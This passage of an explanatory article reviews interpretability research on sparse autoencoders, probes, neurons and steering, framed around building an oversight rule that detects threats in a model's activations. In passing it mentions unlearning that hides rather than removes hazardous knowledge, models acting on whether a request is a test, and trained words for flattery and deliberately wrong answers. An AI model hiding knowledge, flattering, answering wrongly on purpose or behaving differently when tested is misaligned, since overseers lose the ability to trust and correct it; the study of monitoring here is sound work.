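Zhang and colleagues measured absorption at layer 12 of the same model. In Top-K dictionaries of 65,000 features with 20 to 40 active at a time, 22% to 32% of the tokens that the probe classified correctly were absorption cases. With at least 160 active, the rate was no higher than 2.4% in Top-K dictionaries of any size. Allowing more active features therefore reduces absorption, but it has a drawback, which the table shows for the 65,000-feature Top-K dictionaries. In the table, the "general feature" is the main one for a letter, and a "specific feature" is any other feature for which at least half of the tokens belong to that letter.

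| Active features per token | How often the general feature fires when a specific one does | Share of the letter's tokens on which only a specific feature fires | Precision of the general feature | F1 of the general feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 35% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 160 | 91% | 4% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 640 | 99% | 0% | 0.16 | 0.19 |

With 640 active features, absorption disappears, but the general feature for one letter fires on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters. It no longer misses tokens for its own letter because it now fires so broadly.

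### What takes over from the general feature

Chanin and colleagues attribute absorption to hierarchies, in which every example of the specific concept is also an example of the general one. Zhang and colleagues found that real cases rarely look like this. Of the 7,067 absorbing features they identified, none shared even 70% of its tokens with the general feature it replaced. About half of the absorbing features' tokens didn't start with the letter.

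In one dictionary, for example, the main feature for "s" missed 682 test tokens, and one other feature took over 306 of them. That feature fired on "st" anywhere in a token, including "isStatic" and "RestController". "Starts with s" and "contains st" overlap, but neither includes the other. This fits the result with artificial data, where the specific property could sometimes occur alone. Someone looking for features that have taken over from a threat feature could therefore miss some by searching only for kinds of threat. A feature for deadlines, for instance, might have absorbed the threats that set a deadline.

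Researchers may also have to look for many features at once. In one of the sparser dictionaries, a letter had about 79 absorbing features, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens.

Even a complete list of features would miss some tokens. Across all 36 dictionaries, absorption accounted for only 19% of the tokens that a letter's best-fitting feature missed. Many of the others were non-English words, such as Indonesian verbs, whose first letter the model represents weakly, so additional features would have little information to recover.

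### Concepts that lie on a curve

So far each concept has had a direction of its own, but some concepts vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a day, an age, a temperature or a colour. The resulting activations formed smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds. The days of the week formed a loop. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually, which suggests that the model uses the curve.

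As a simplified example, suppose a model represents the time of year as a point on a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary may use only one feature for each date. With twelve evenly spaced features, each covers a slice of 30 degrees. A date at the edge of a slice is 15 degrees from the nearest feature's direction, which leaves a squared error of about 0.067. With 24 features, the largest squared error falls to about 0.017. A bigger dictionary can always reduce the error by cutting the circle into smaller slices, and the loss does not reward slices that match the calendar.

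Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling. In the alternative, which they call capture, a small fixed group of features together reconstructs the whole curve. Three features with directions spaced 120 degrees apart would be enough for the circle if two could fire at once. The group would then correspond to the time of year, though no single feature would correspond to a month or a season.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama's activations and counted the features needed to rebuild the curves that concepts such as years form there. The number was well above the number of dimensions each curve occupied, because many features covered overlapping stretches. For calendar years, most autoencoders had some features that responded to the last digit, and so fired once every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. A rule about the 1990s might need only one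 of these features, while a rule about all years after 1987 would need a combination. If a model represents the seriousness of a threat in the same way, a feature found using blatant threats may cover only one end of the range.

Features that belong to the same curve are hard to group afterwards. They don't need to point in similar directions, and features for distant parts of the curve may never fire together. Bhalla and colleagues took three features each for colours, days and temperatures and tried to sort them back into their groups. Comparing the features' directions failed. Checking which features fired together or excluded one another worked much better, and also revealed a curve nobody had labelled, for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They describe such grouping as a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once make it unreliable.

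### Different features from different training runs

If a curve or surface can be divided in many equally good ways, chance may determine which division a dictionary learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of dictionaries on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a partner in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

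Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared only 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more dictionaries increased the share of features with a match only slowly. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

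Most of these results are for Top-K dictionaries, and ReLU dictionaries agreed more. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies using smaller ReLU dictionaries had found more than 90% of features shared on GPT-2. Longer training also increased agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Absorption is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. If it were, allowing more features to fire should have made the dictionaries agree more, but it made them agree less.

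Some of the unshared features had accurate labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest feature in the other dictionary was unrelated. Whether a search for that concept succeeded would therefore have depended on the random seed, and the same could be true of a search for threats.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give reasons to worry less about features that change between seeds. They found that the features that recur across seeds account for most of a dictionary's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording. They also reflect low-dimensional regions of activation space that do recur, although each dictionary divides these regions differently.

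This could happen with the circle. One dictionary might cover its plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction has a cosine of 0.5 with its nearest counterparts, so Paulo and Belrose's test would find no shared features, even though both dictionaries represent the same plane. Low overlap between seeds is therefore a good reason not to rely on one feature from one run, but weaker evidence that the dictionaries have found different concepts. Concepts that are rare in the training text, as threats may be, remain a concern.

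A feature that does recur may still not be a basic unit. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, copied features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some could replace a similar feature already there. Others improved the reconstruction when added, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. But Leask also found that many features in large dictionaries were combinations of features from a smaller one, by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. Chanin and colleagues cite an example from earlier work, in which a feature for Einstein broke down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". One would expect the last part if the Einstein feature had absorbed the spelling.

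Leask concludes that researchers should either look for basic units with other methods or choose a dictionary size that suits the task. For an oversight rule, that means testing several dictionaries on labelled threats instead of assuming that the largest is best.

### When one feature can separate a concept, and when a group can

Zhang and colleagues' convex hull conditions, introduced earlier, limit even ideally placed ReLU features. A single feature can pick out a concept only if the hull of the examples is separate from the hull of the non-examples, while a group of features joined with "and" needs only that no non-example lies inside the hull of the examples.

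Suppose a model represents temperature as a position on a line, and the concept is "mild", meaning between 15 and 25 degrees. No single boundary separates the mild examples from the rest, because cold examples lie on one side and hot ones on the other. Joining a feature for "above 15" and a feature for "below 25" with "and" does separate them. For the opposite concept, "extreme", no group of features joined with "and" can work, because the mild examples lie between the cold and the hot ones. Two features joined with "or" would work, but Zhang and colleagues' theorems cover only "and".

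In tests of trained dictionaries on artificial clusters of points, the best single ReLU feature for a cluster surrounded by others had an F1 of 0.405, and seven features joined with "and" reached 0.887. A cluster at the edge needed only one well-placed feature for a perfect score. But in a dictionary without such a feature, the best single one scored 0.475 and three together scored 0.996. A concept can thus need several features because of its position or because the dictionary lacks a well-placed feature.

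Joining features with "and", so that all of them must fire, also loses examples. If three features each fire on 80% of threats, all three may fire together on as few as 40%. In experiments on Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues combined every feature that fired on at least 70% of a letter's tokens. The combination covered less than 70% of the letter's tokens in 99% of cases for ReLU dictionaries and 84% for Top-K.

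They then tested 15 concepts in real data: ten kinds of object in photographs and the five possible star ratings in Yelp reviews. With ReLU dictionaries, 13 of the 15 did best with several features. Using five features raised the F1 for tench, a kind of fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. But across both ReLU and Top-K dictionaries, 12 of the 15 concepts got their highest score from a single Top-K feature.

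A Top-K feature fires only when its score is among the *k* highest, so the other features help determine where it fires. A single Top-K feature can respond within a complicated region that several ReLU features would be needed to outline. This is good evidence that a concept that needs a group of features in one dictionary may need only one in another. It is consistent with Klotz and colleagues' result, because Zhang and colleagues compared single features with "and" groups, while Klotz and colleagues joined theirs with "or". Also, the highest of several scores may still be too low to trigger an alarm.

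### Letters in 36 dictionaries

The result was less favourable for language models. Zhang and colleagues tested 36 ReLU and Top-K dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, with 4,000 to 65,000 features, on 168,964 tokens made up of English letters. For each of the 26 letters, they found the most specific feature in each dictionary that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. They counted the feature as a match if at least 70% of the tokens it fired on started with that letter.

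Only 5% of the 936 dictionary-letter pairs passed. The pass rate was 9% for Top-K dictionaries and 2% for ReLU dictionaries. Choosing the feature with the best F1 for each letter also gave a 5% pass rate. The model did represent the first letter, since a linear probe identified it with 95.8% accuracy.

In 55% of the pairs, the feature was too broad. It fired on nearly all the tokens that start with one letter, and did this for no other letter, but it fired on about 2.7 times as many tokens as start with that letter. The extra tokens often had the letter in second position. The feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", which contain a "b" further along. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the dictionaries learned something like "the letter near the start", which is close to the human concept but not the same.

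A language model's written description of the feature for "b" scored 0.93 on a held-out sample with a fixed number of tokens from each group, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55. Most of the errors didn't show up in the sample because of its convenient proportions, as with the earlier alarm that did well when one message in ten was a threat.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a larger set of 1,628 concepts. They mapped each concept to its most specific feature, then mapped that feature back to the smallest concept that covered at least 70% of it. Only 0.3% of the concepts mapped back to themselves, while 37.5% mapped back to something broader. The 0.3% figure overstates the problem, because 1,420 of the concepts were two-letter or three-letter beginnings of words, such as "str", and there is no reason to expect a dictionary to have a feature for each one. Single letters are a fairer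 test, but they still mapped back to themselves only 6% of the time.

The dictionaries also arranged concepts differently from how people do. Every token that starts with "tw" also starts with "t", but in one dictionary the best feature for "tw" was the feature for "w". Weekdays and months often had their own features, but in 60% of cases a word list like these wasn't inside the feature for its broader group, such as "time", compared with 13% for random subsets of the same size.

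Starting from the features gave more orderly results. When a narrow feature lay inside another fairly specific one, the narrow feature's concept was a kind of the other's in 70% of the pairs tested. Features for Reuters and CNN, for example, lay inside a feature for news media. But 87% of nested features lay inside a very broad one, and there the relationship was rarely meaningful.

The study tested mostly spelling, on isolated tokens, and the researchers set the 70% thresholds by hand. Dictionaries may do better on concepts that have more effect on what the model writes. But first letters are about as clearly defined as a concept can be, and "threat" is harder to check because no spelling rule defines it.

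### Hierarchical dictionaries

One response to absorption is to train dictionaries so that general and specific features can fire together. Matryoshka sparse autoencoders do this by training several nested versions of a dictionary at once. In one type, the first few hundred features might have to reconstruct the activations without the rest, which keeps them general. In another, the nested versions differ in how many features may fire. Other designs build in a hierarchy by giving each general feature its own set of specific ones.

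In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared five such designs with an ordinary Top-K dictionary on image data. They distinguished general features from specific ones mainly by how often one fired when another did. The ordinary dictionary already grouped features sensibly, but its general features seldom fired together with the specific features that belonged to them.

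Matryoshka dictionaries reduced this kind of absorption. The type that limits the number of active features did best and was the only one to produce many hierarchies with more than two levels. In one of them, a feature for birds contained a feature for chickens, which contained features for roosters, hens and eggs. The bird feature also covered angels, presumably because they have wings. Another general feature covered swimming pools and billiards tables, which share the word "pool".

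A milder form of absorption remained. When a general and a specific feature both fired, the general one tended to respond more weakly as the specific one responded more strongly. A general feature for threats might therefore fire most weakly on the clearest cases of blackmail, and raising a detection rule's threshold to reduce false alarms would make it miss those cases first.

Building the hierarchy in directly made features fire together more consistently, but the hierarchy didn't mean much because the supposedly specific features were often more general than the ones above them. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse dictionary with consistent activations may be more useful than a sparser one with inconsistent activations. But Zhang and colleagues' features became far too broad when too many could fire, so there is a limit to how far sparsity can usefully be reduced.

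### Block-sparse dictionaries

For concepts that lie on curves or surfaces, *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces single directions with blocks of several directions. The sparsity penalty or limit applies to the number or total strength of active blocks, so the directions inside an active block can combine freely. The block's overall activation measures how strongly the concept is present, and the relative activations of its directions give the position on the curve or surface.

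On artificial data made by adding together known curves and surfaces, individual blocks reproduced 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, while the features of a Top-K dictionary reproduced about 53%. The test favours the block method because the data have exactly the structure it assumes.

The results from real vision models are more persuasive. Earlier researchers had found neurons in InceptionV1 that each respond to curved lines at a particular angle, and an ordinary dictionary divides the angles even more finely. A single block covered all the angles. In DINOv3, a more recent vision model, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when Fel and colleagues gave them sixteen. The best single block for an ImageNet category, such as a type of animal, had a higher F1 than the best ordinary feature at every level of sparsity tested.

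These tests cover only vision models, so they don't show whether a block could hold all kinds of threat in a language model. Blocks also don't remove the incentive for absorption. If the general and specific concepts are in different blocks, training still favors activating one block over two.

A block can also cover more than a rule needs to detect. One of Fel and colleagues' blocks covers both cabbages and cauliflowers, with a smooth range of images between them. An alarm for cauliflowers would have to specify a region inside the block, and finding that region would again require labelled examples.

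## When no feature matches the concept

A rule's author may search several dictionaries and find no feature, group or block that fires on threats and little else. This can happen for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The model may have the concept, but the dictionary missed it because it is rare. The information may be in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The model may not distinguish threats from other messages, or it may sort messages into categories that people have no words for.

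### Probing the reconstruction as well as the activations

Labelled examples separate most of these cases. A sparse autoencoder divides the activations *x* into a reconstruction *x̂* and a remainder *e*. A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, so the part of its score that depends on the input divides in the same way:

*x* = *x̂* + *e*

*w*·*x* = *w*·*x̂* + *w*·*e*

Suppose a probe's total averages 3 higher for threats than for other messages, and *w*·*e* accounts for 2.5 of that difference. Most of what this probe uses is then missing from the reconstruction, *x̂*. Other weights might still find the concept there, so the next step is to train a new probe on *x̂* alone. If the new probe also does badly, the dictionary has lost the information.

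Training a probe on *e* instead can mislead. In the earlier example with a sparsity penalty, a property of strength 2 produced an activation of 1.8, which left 0.2 in the remainder. A probe might detect threats from that remainder even if the dictionary had a good threat feature.

| Situation | Probe on activations | Probe on reconstruction | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept too rare for the dictionary | Works | May work, through other features | A dictionary trained on more examples gains a feature for it |
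| Information left in the remainder | Works | Does much worse | More examples and larger dictionaries of the same type don't help |
| Concept not represented | At chance | At chance | The result holds at other layers and with more examples |
| Model uses different categories | Often works partly | Often works partly | The errors follow a pattern, and a redrawn concept fits better |

The first two rows overlap because a rare concept without a feature will often end up in the remainder. In practice, they differ in whether more examples would fix the problem.

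### Rare concepts and dictionary size

The best-known measurements date from 2024, when Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. To look for a concept's feature, they gave the model the concept's name, took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token, and had a person judge whether any of their automatic labels named the concept. This method would miss a borough's feature if it ranked sixth or lower, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

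Researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four groups (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and compared how often each concept appeared in text with whether it had a feature. Common elements almost always had a feature, but rare ones did not. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when it appeared roughly once in every *N* tokens, where *N* is the number of features that ever fire. Only about 12 million features in the largest dictionary ever fired, so a concept had to appear about once in every 12 million tokens to have an even chance of a feature there.

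If a particular kind of threat appears once in 100 million tokens, this relationship implies that the dictionary would need about 100 million working features. If the same proportion of features went unused, it would need about 280 million in total.

Later work suggests that this estimate may be optimistic. The relationship makes sense if each concept takes one feature and the dictionary learns the most common concepts first. But a common concept that lies on a curve can take up many features, like the circle in the earlier example. For this reason, a dictionary of 100 million features in one 2025 simulation found only about 3 million distinct concepts.

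Adding training examples takes fewer resources than adding features. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried this for detecting harmful requests by training dictionaries on chat data. This closed about half of the gap between probes on features and ordinary probes, but the ordinary probes still did better.

A combination of other features may still identify a concept that has no feature of its own. The Anthropic researchers pointed out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and a feature for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Zhang and colleagues left one category out of a dictionary's training images and found that combinations of the learned features still partly detected that category.

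A feature missing from one dictionary may be present in another, since two dictionaries trained from different random starting points can share fewer than half of their features. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared dictionaries from different models. The researchers paired features that fired on the same tokens, then checked whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two spaces. In the middle layers they often were, so a feature found in one model might guide a search in another. But the researchers dropped pairs whose strongest tokens had no keyword in common, and this kind of filtering raised the scores considerably. The result provides little evidence about features that have no counterpart.

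Examining a different kind of unit can also reveal a match. InceptionV1's curve neurons leave gaps between the angles they cover. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found features for some of the missing angles. Someone who had checked only neurons would have wrongly concluded that the network couldn't detect those curves.

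### What the dictionary fails to rebuild

Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. OpenAI measured how such losses affect a model's performance by replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

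Some of what a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct is systematic. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a linear function of the activations could predict about half of the error and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger autoencoders also mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. Both results would be unlikely if random noise caused the errors. But predictable error doesn't necessarily contain anything a person would call a concept.

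The percentage of variance a dictionary explains is also a poor guide to whether it is missing a particular concept. Suppose a direction representing threats is active on one token in 100,000 and accounts for a tenth of the activations' variance on those tokens. It then contributes about one millionth of the total variance, so a dictionary could explain 99.9% of the variance without having any feature for threats.

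For more common concepts, the remainder is probably not the usual reason that no feature matches. In the newest comparison on Kantamneni and colleagues' task, probes on features scored the same as probes on raw activations, so the features must have kept most of what the probes needed. When a probe on all the features works and no single feature does, the concept is spread across features rather than missing from them.

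### When a probe stays at chance

A model can also lack the concept. If a threat is written in a cipher the model cannot read, the activations still contain the text in some form, but nothing in the model represents it as a threat. A linear probe for threats should then score near 0.5 on new examples.

How near depends on the size of the test. If the probe has learned nothing and the test set contains *m* threats and *n* other messages, the standard deviation of its AUROC is

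√((*m* + *n* + 1) ÷ (12*mn*))

With 50 of each, this is 0.058, so a useless probe will score between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of tests. A score of 0.58 therefore wouldn't establish that the concept is present, and 0.52 wouldn't rule out a weak signal. With 500 of each, the range narrows to 0.46–0.54.

A score at chance can also come from a faulty experiment. The probe may read the wrong layer or token, or have too few training examples. Researchers can check for this by running the same procedure, with the same number of examples, on a distinction the model certainly makes, such as questions versus statements. If that probe also fails, the failure on threats is little evidence that the model doesn't represent them.

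Because the concept may not lie along a direction, one can also try a probe with a hidden layer, but only alongside a control task.

If a model can sort threats from complaints when asked, it must compute the difference somewhere. But a model that can't or won't sort them may still have the information. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined open models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, even though the models answered fewer questions correctly.

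### Categories without a human name

A probe may also do moderately well because the human category only partly overlaps with one the model uses. Zhang and colleagues' letter features are a mild case of this mismatch, since "the letter near the start" is a short description in English.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for categories without starting from human ones. They took pairs of features from Gemma-2-2B and examined the tokens on which both fired. A rule described 31% of these overlaps well, compared with 1% to 4% of the sets of tokens on which one feature fired without the other. The overlap between a feature for forms of "add" and one for verbs related to sorting contained "add", "insert" and "delete". The researchers could not identify a meaning for other overlaps, even when the features fired together 18 times as often as chance would predict, so frequent joint firing is not enough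 to establish a new concept.

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, is a stronger test because it plays better than any person and learned without human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues searched its activations for concepts that chess players might not have. Using positions where AlphaZero had considered a good line of play and a worse one, they found directions with few non-zero weights that scored the good line higher. They discarded directions that activations from human games could explain about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games, and directions that they couldn't teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero using example positions.

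Four grandmasters then tried puzzles built from the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to some of them, and tried new puzzles. All four improved. The researchers did not explain the concepts in words. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, describes the players' comments as showing some explicit understanding, though it is hard to judge how complete. The sample was small, and some of the gain could have come from practice with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

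The method could be adapted to test an unnamed category in a language model by showing people examples on which a feature fires and examples on which it doesn't, then asking them to classify new ones. If they learn to do this, the category is usable even without a name. Failure is harder to interpret, because the category may be meaningless or just too hard for them. The weaker version of AlphaZero helped separate these cases, since a direction that couldn't be taught even to another network was a poor candidate for a real concept.

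### Inventing words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people should invent words for concepts that machines have learned and people haven't, and for concepts that people want machines to understand. A useful word needs the right level of detail. A word for a single activation pattern would be too specific to reuse, and a word as broad as "good" would explain little.

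Their method adds one new word to a language model's vocabulary. The researchers train only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, using requests that contain the word and responses that show the intended property. In their first experiments, one new word controlled the length of responses and another made repeated responses more varied.

Hewitt and colleagues extended this later in 2025 to flattery, deliberately wrong answers and other properties. They also asked the model to explain each new word. To check an explanation, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the model's responses still had the property. Some explanations passed even though they contained words that seem unrelated to the property, so a person judging them by how sensible they sounded would have rejected them.

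The experiments show that a model can follow a new word, but the researchers chose most of the properties themselves. To apply an oversight rule, an overseer has to detect when the model uses a category in ordinary work, without the word in the prompt, and the experiments don't show how to do that.

### Neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things

The argument over polysemantic neurons is partly about how often models have categories like these. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to related ones during training, which the essay calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

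Cammarata's account could explain how the neuron developed, but the examples that activate it may not all share one property. Someone looking for a feature for home repairs would be right to reject the neuron because it also fires on fragments of other words, even if the account is correct.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and data the same. At least 99% of the neurons in the new version's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original's. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for specific cars. If this holds generally, a search for a narrow concept may fail in a small model because the model doesn't divide the category that finely.

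Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata cautions that these preliminary figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job. A skeptic could add that almost any two things have something in common if one can choose the description afterwards.

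Prediction is a better test, because a description invented to fit old examples should fail on new ones. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in a related model, then had another model use them to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, which makes the test easy for the reasons given earlier. New text written from the descriptions also activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which is harder to achieve.

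Shone and Dunlap found that some neurons activated by unrelated concepts have the same effect on the model's output in each case. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel of John. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", which the automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

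Other results are mixed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons could account for a model's behaviour as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Someone reading the neurons therefore has far more to read in a larger model, though this doesn't show that individual neurons are incoherent.

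For the threats rule, neurons are at least worth checking because they require no dictionary or labels. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons selected by an AI agent or a similarity search generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Whether a belief needs a state of its own

All these searches assume that each concept or belief a model has corresponds to something separable inside it. Philosophers questioned this assumption long before language models. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon began with how people ordinarily explain behaviour. Suppose Alice wants to read her email and to talk to her research assistant, and believes she can do either at the office. If she goes, it makes sense to say that she went for the email and that her belief about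 the assistant, though she had it, played no part. Such explanations treat beliefs as separate states that have meanings and can each cause behaviour on their own.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network to judge 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained a second network on the same statements plus "fish have eggs". The second network's weights differed throughout, and no particular weight or unit stored the extra statement. Every judgement used nearly all the weights, so the researchers argued it made no sense to ask which stored belief had caused a given output. They concluded that if human memory works like this, beliefs as people ordinarily understand them don't exist.

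Andy Clark replied that they had looked at the wrong level of description. Researchers had grouped hidden activations by similarity in NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, and found that vowels and consonants formed separate clusters. Nobody could have seen this by reading the weights one by one. Researchers who use probes and dictionaries also look for patterns across many units.

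Paul Smolensky gave a more mathematical reply, which is easiest to see in a network without hidden units. If *p* is the list of numbers that encodes "dogs have fur", the network accepts the statement when

*w*·*p* > θ

where θ is a fixed threshold. Two networks can have completely different weights *w* and both satisfy this inequality, so they do have something in common that corresponds to the statement. But the same weights must satisfy a similar inequality for every other statement the network has learned. The shared property therefore doesn't make the belief separable, and changing the weights to remove one belief may disturb others.

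Daniel Dennett instead rejected the demand for a separate inner state behind each belief. In his view, saying that someone believes something describes a pattern in their behaviour, and that pattern can be real whatever produces it. This justifies ordinary talk about beliefs but doesn't help with an oversight rule, which needs a quantity to measure.

The rule's author faces a case like Alice's. A model might refuse a request because it represents the request as harmful or because it represents it as a test, and it may do both. A probe could detect both representations without showing which one led to the refusal.

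Results from language models support a position between that of Ramsey and colleagues and that of their critics. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, so the fact wasn't stored in one place. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, which is more structure than Ramsey and colleagues expected. Their argument was conditional in any case, and researchers have to test each model to find out whether a given belief can be separated from the rest.

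### What to try before concluding that a concept is absent

No one can rule out a concept by reading through a complete inventory of a model's contents, because none exists. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to decompose models fully, has shifted towards nearer-term safety work. A practical search can instead go from the cheapest checks to the most expensive:

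1. Ask the model to sort the labelled examples. If it succeeds, the concept is present in some form. If it fails, continue anyway.
2. Train a linear probe on the activations at several layers and token positions, with a control task and a second concept that the model is known to distinguish.
3. If the probe works, use it, or look for a matching unit. Try groups of features, other dictionaries and neurons before training a new dictionary on text rich in the concept. Compare a probe on the reconstruction to find out whether the dictionary has lost the information.
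4. If the probe works only partly, sort its errors by kind. If it confuses threats with ultimatums in business negotiations, for example, see whether a concept that includes both fits better, and whether the rule could use it.
5. If the probe stays at chance, collect more examples and try a small nonlinear probe with the same controls.
6. If that fails too, look for what the model does distinguish, starting from features that are active on many of the threats. People can try to learn these categories from examples, as the grandmasters did.

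If no method finds the concept, the author can report that it was undetectable in that model with the layers, probes and number of examples tested. Any rule that depends on reading the concept from the activations should then be postponed, and the overseer will have to either rely on the model's text and actions or train the concept into the model.

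## Testing whether changing a feature changes only its concept

If a search finds a feature that fires on threats and little else, the rule's author still knows only what the feature responds to. A model can encode a property without using it, as Ying and colleagues' results on truth suggest. In that case, an alert based on the feature may still work, but a rule that switches the feature off won't stop threats.

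In a sparse autoencoder, the weights that determine when a feature fires are separate from the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction, so it does not specifically train a feature to affect what the model writes, or to affect only one thing.

### How a steering test works

In a steering test, researchers set a feature to a chosen value, let the model continue its computation, and measure what changes. If *h* is the list of activations, *f* the feature's current activation, *m* the highest activation it reached in the training data and *d* its decoder direction, one common version replaces *h* with

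*h* + (α*m* − *f*)*d*

where α sets the strength. With *m* = 4, *f* = 1 and α = 5, the researchers add 19*d*. Adding this difference, instead of substituting the whole reconstruction, preserves whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild.

The researchers then have to measure other concepts as well as the target, as Pitcher and colleagues did in their brain stimulation experiment. An increase in threats after steering a threat feature doesn't show whether the steering also made the model ruder, more formal or worse at arithmetic.

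### Steering one of four concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested several concepts at once. They used an artificial grammar to generate 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence had labels for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several types of sparse autoencoder on the activations that these sentences produced in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

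Before steering anything, they checked how well the features tracked the four concepts. Most features were useful for predicting only one concept, but each concept needed many features, as one would expect from feature splitting. Probes improved substantially as the number of features they could use rose to at least ten, and with ReLU dictionaries they were still improving at 50.

Mueller and colleagues also chose some training sets in which two labels, such as science and positive sentiment, tended to occur together, then tested the methods on sentences where the labels varied independently. Most methods, including ordinary probes trained on labels, became worse at separating the concepts once the correlation in training exceeded 0.5. The sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from the differences between pairs of activations, did not get worse until the correlation reached 1. If most threats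 in a training set are also angry, a feature that seems to track threats may partly track anger.

For the steering test, they picked the feature with the largest estimated effect on each target and set it to five times its highest activation. They measured the result with probes on the model's last layer. Their score for how far a feature affects only its own concept is

steering selectivity = size of the change in the target ÷ total size of the changes in other concepts

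Selectivity is the change in the target value divided by the total change in the values of other concepts. Each change is in the log probability that a probe assigns to a value. The total leaves out other values of the target's own concept, because making a sentence more scientific necessarily makes it less like news. For example, if steering towards science changes the target by 2, and the changes in the seven values of voice, tense and sentiment add up to 8, selectivity is 2/8, or 0.25.

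The table gives the average selectivity for each type of dictionary, with the best score for any feature in brackets.

| Dictionary | Correlation in training | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.16) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.06) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.25 (1.21) |
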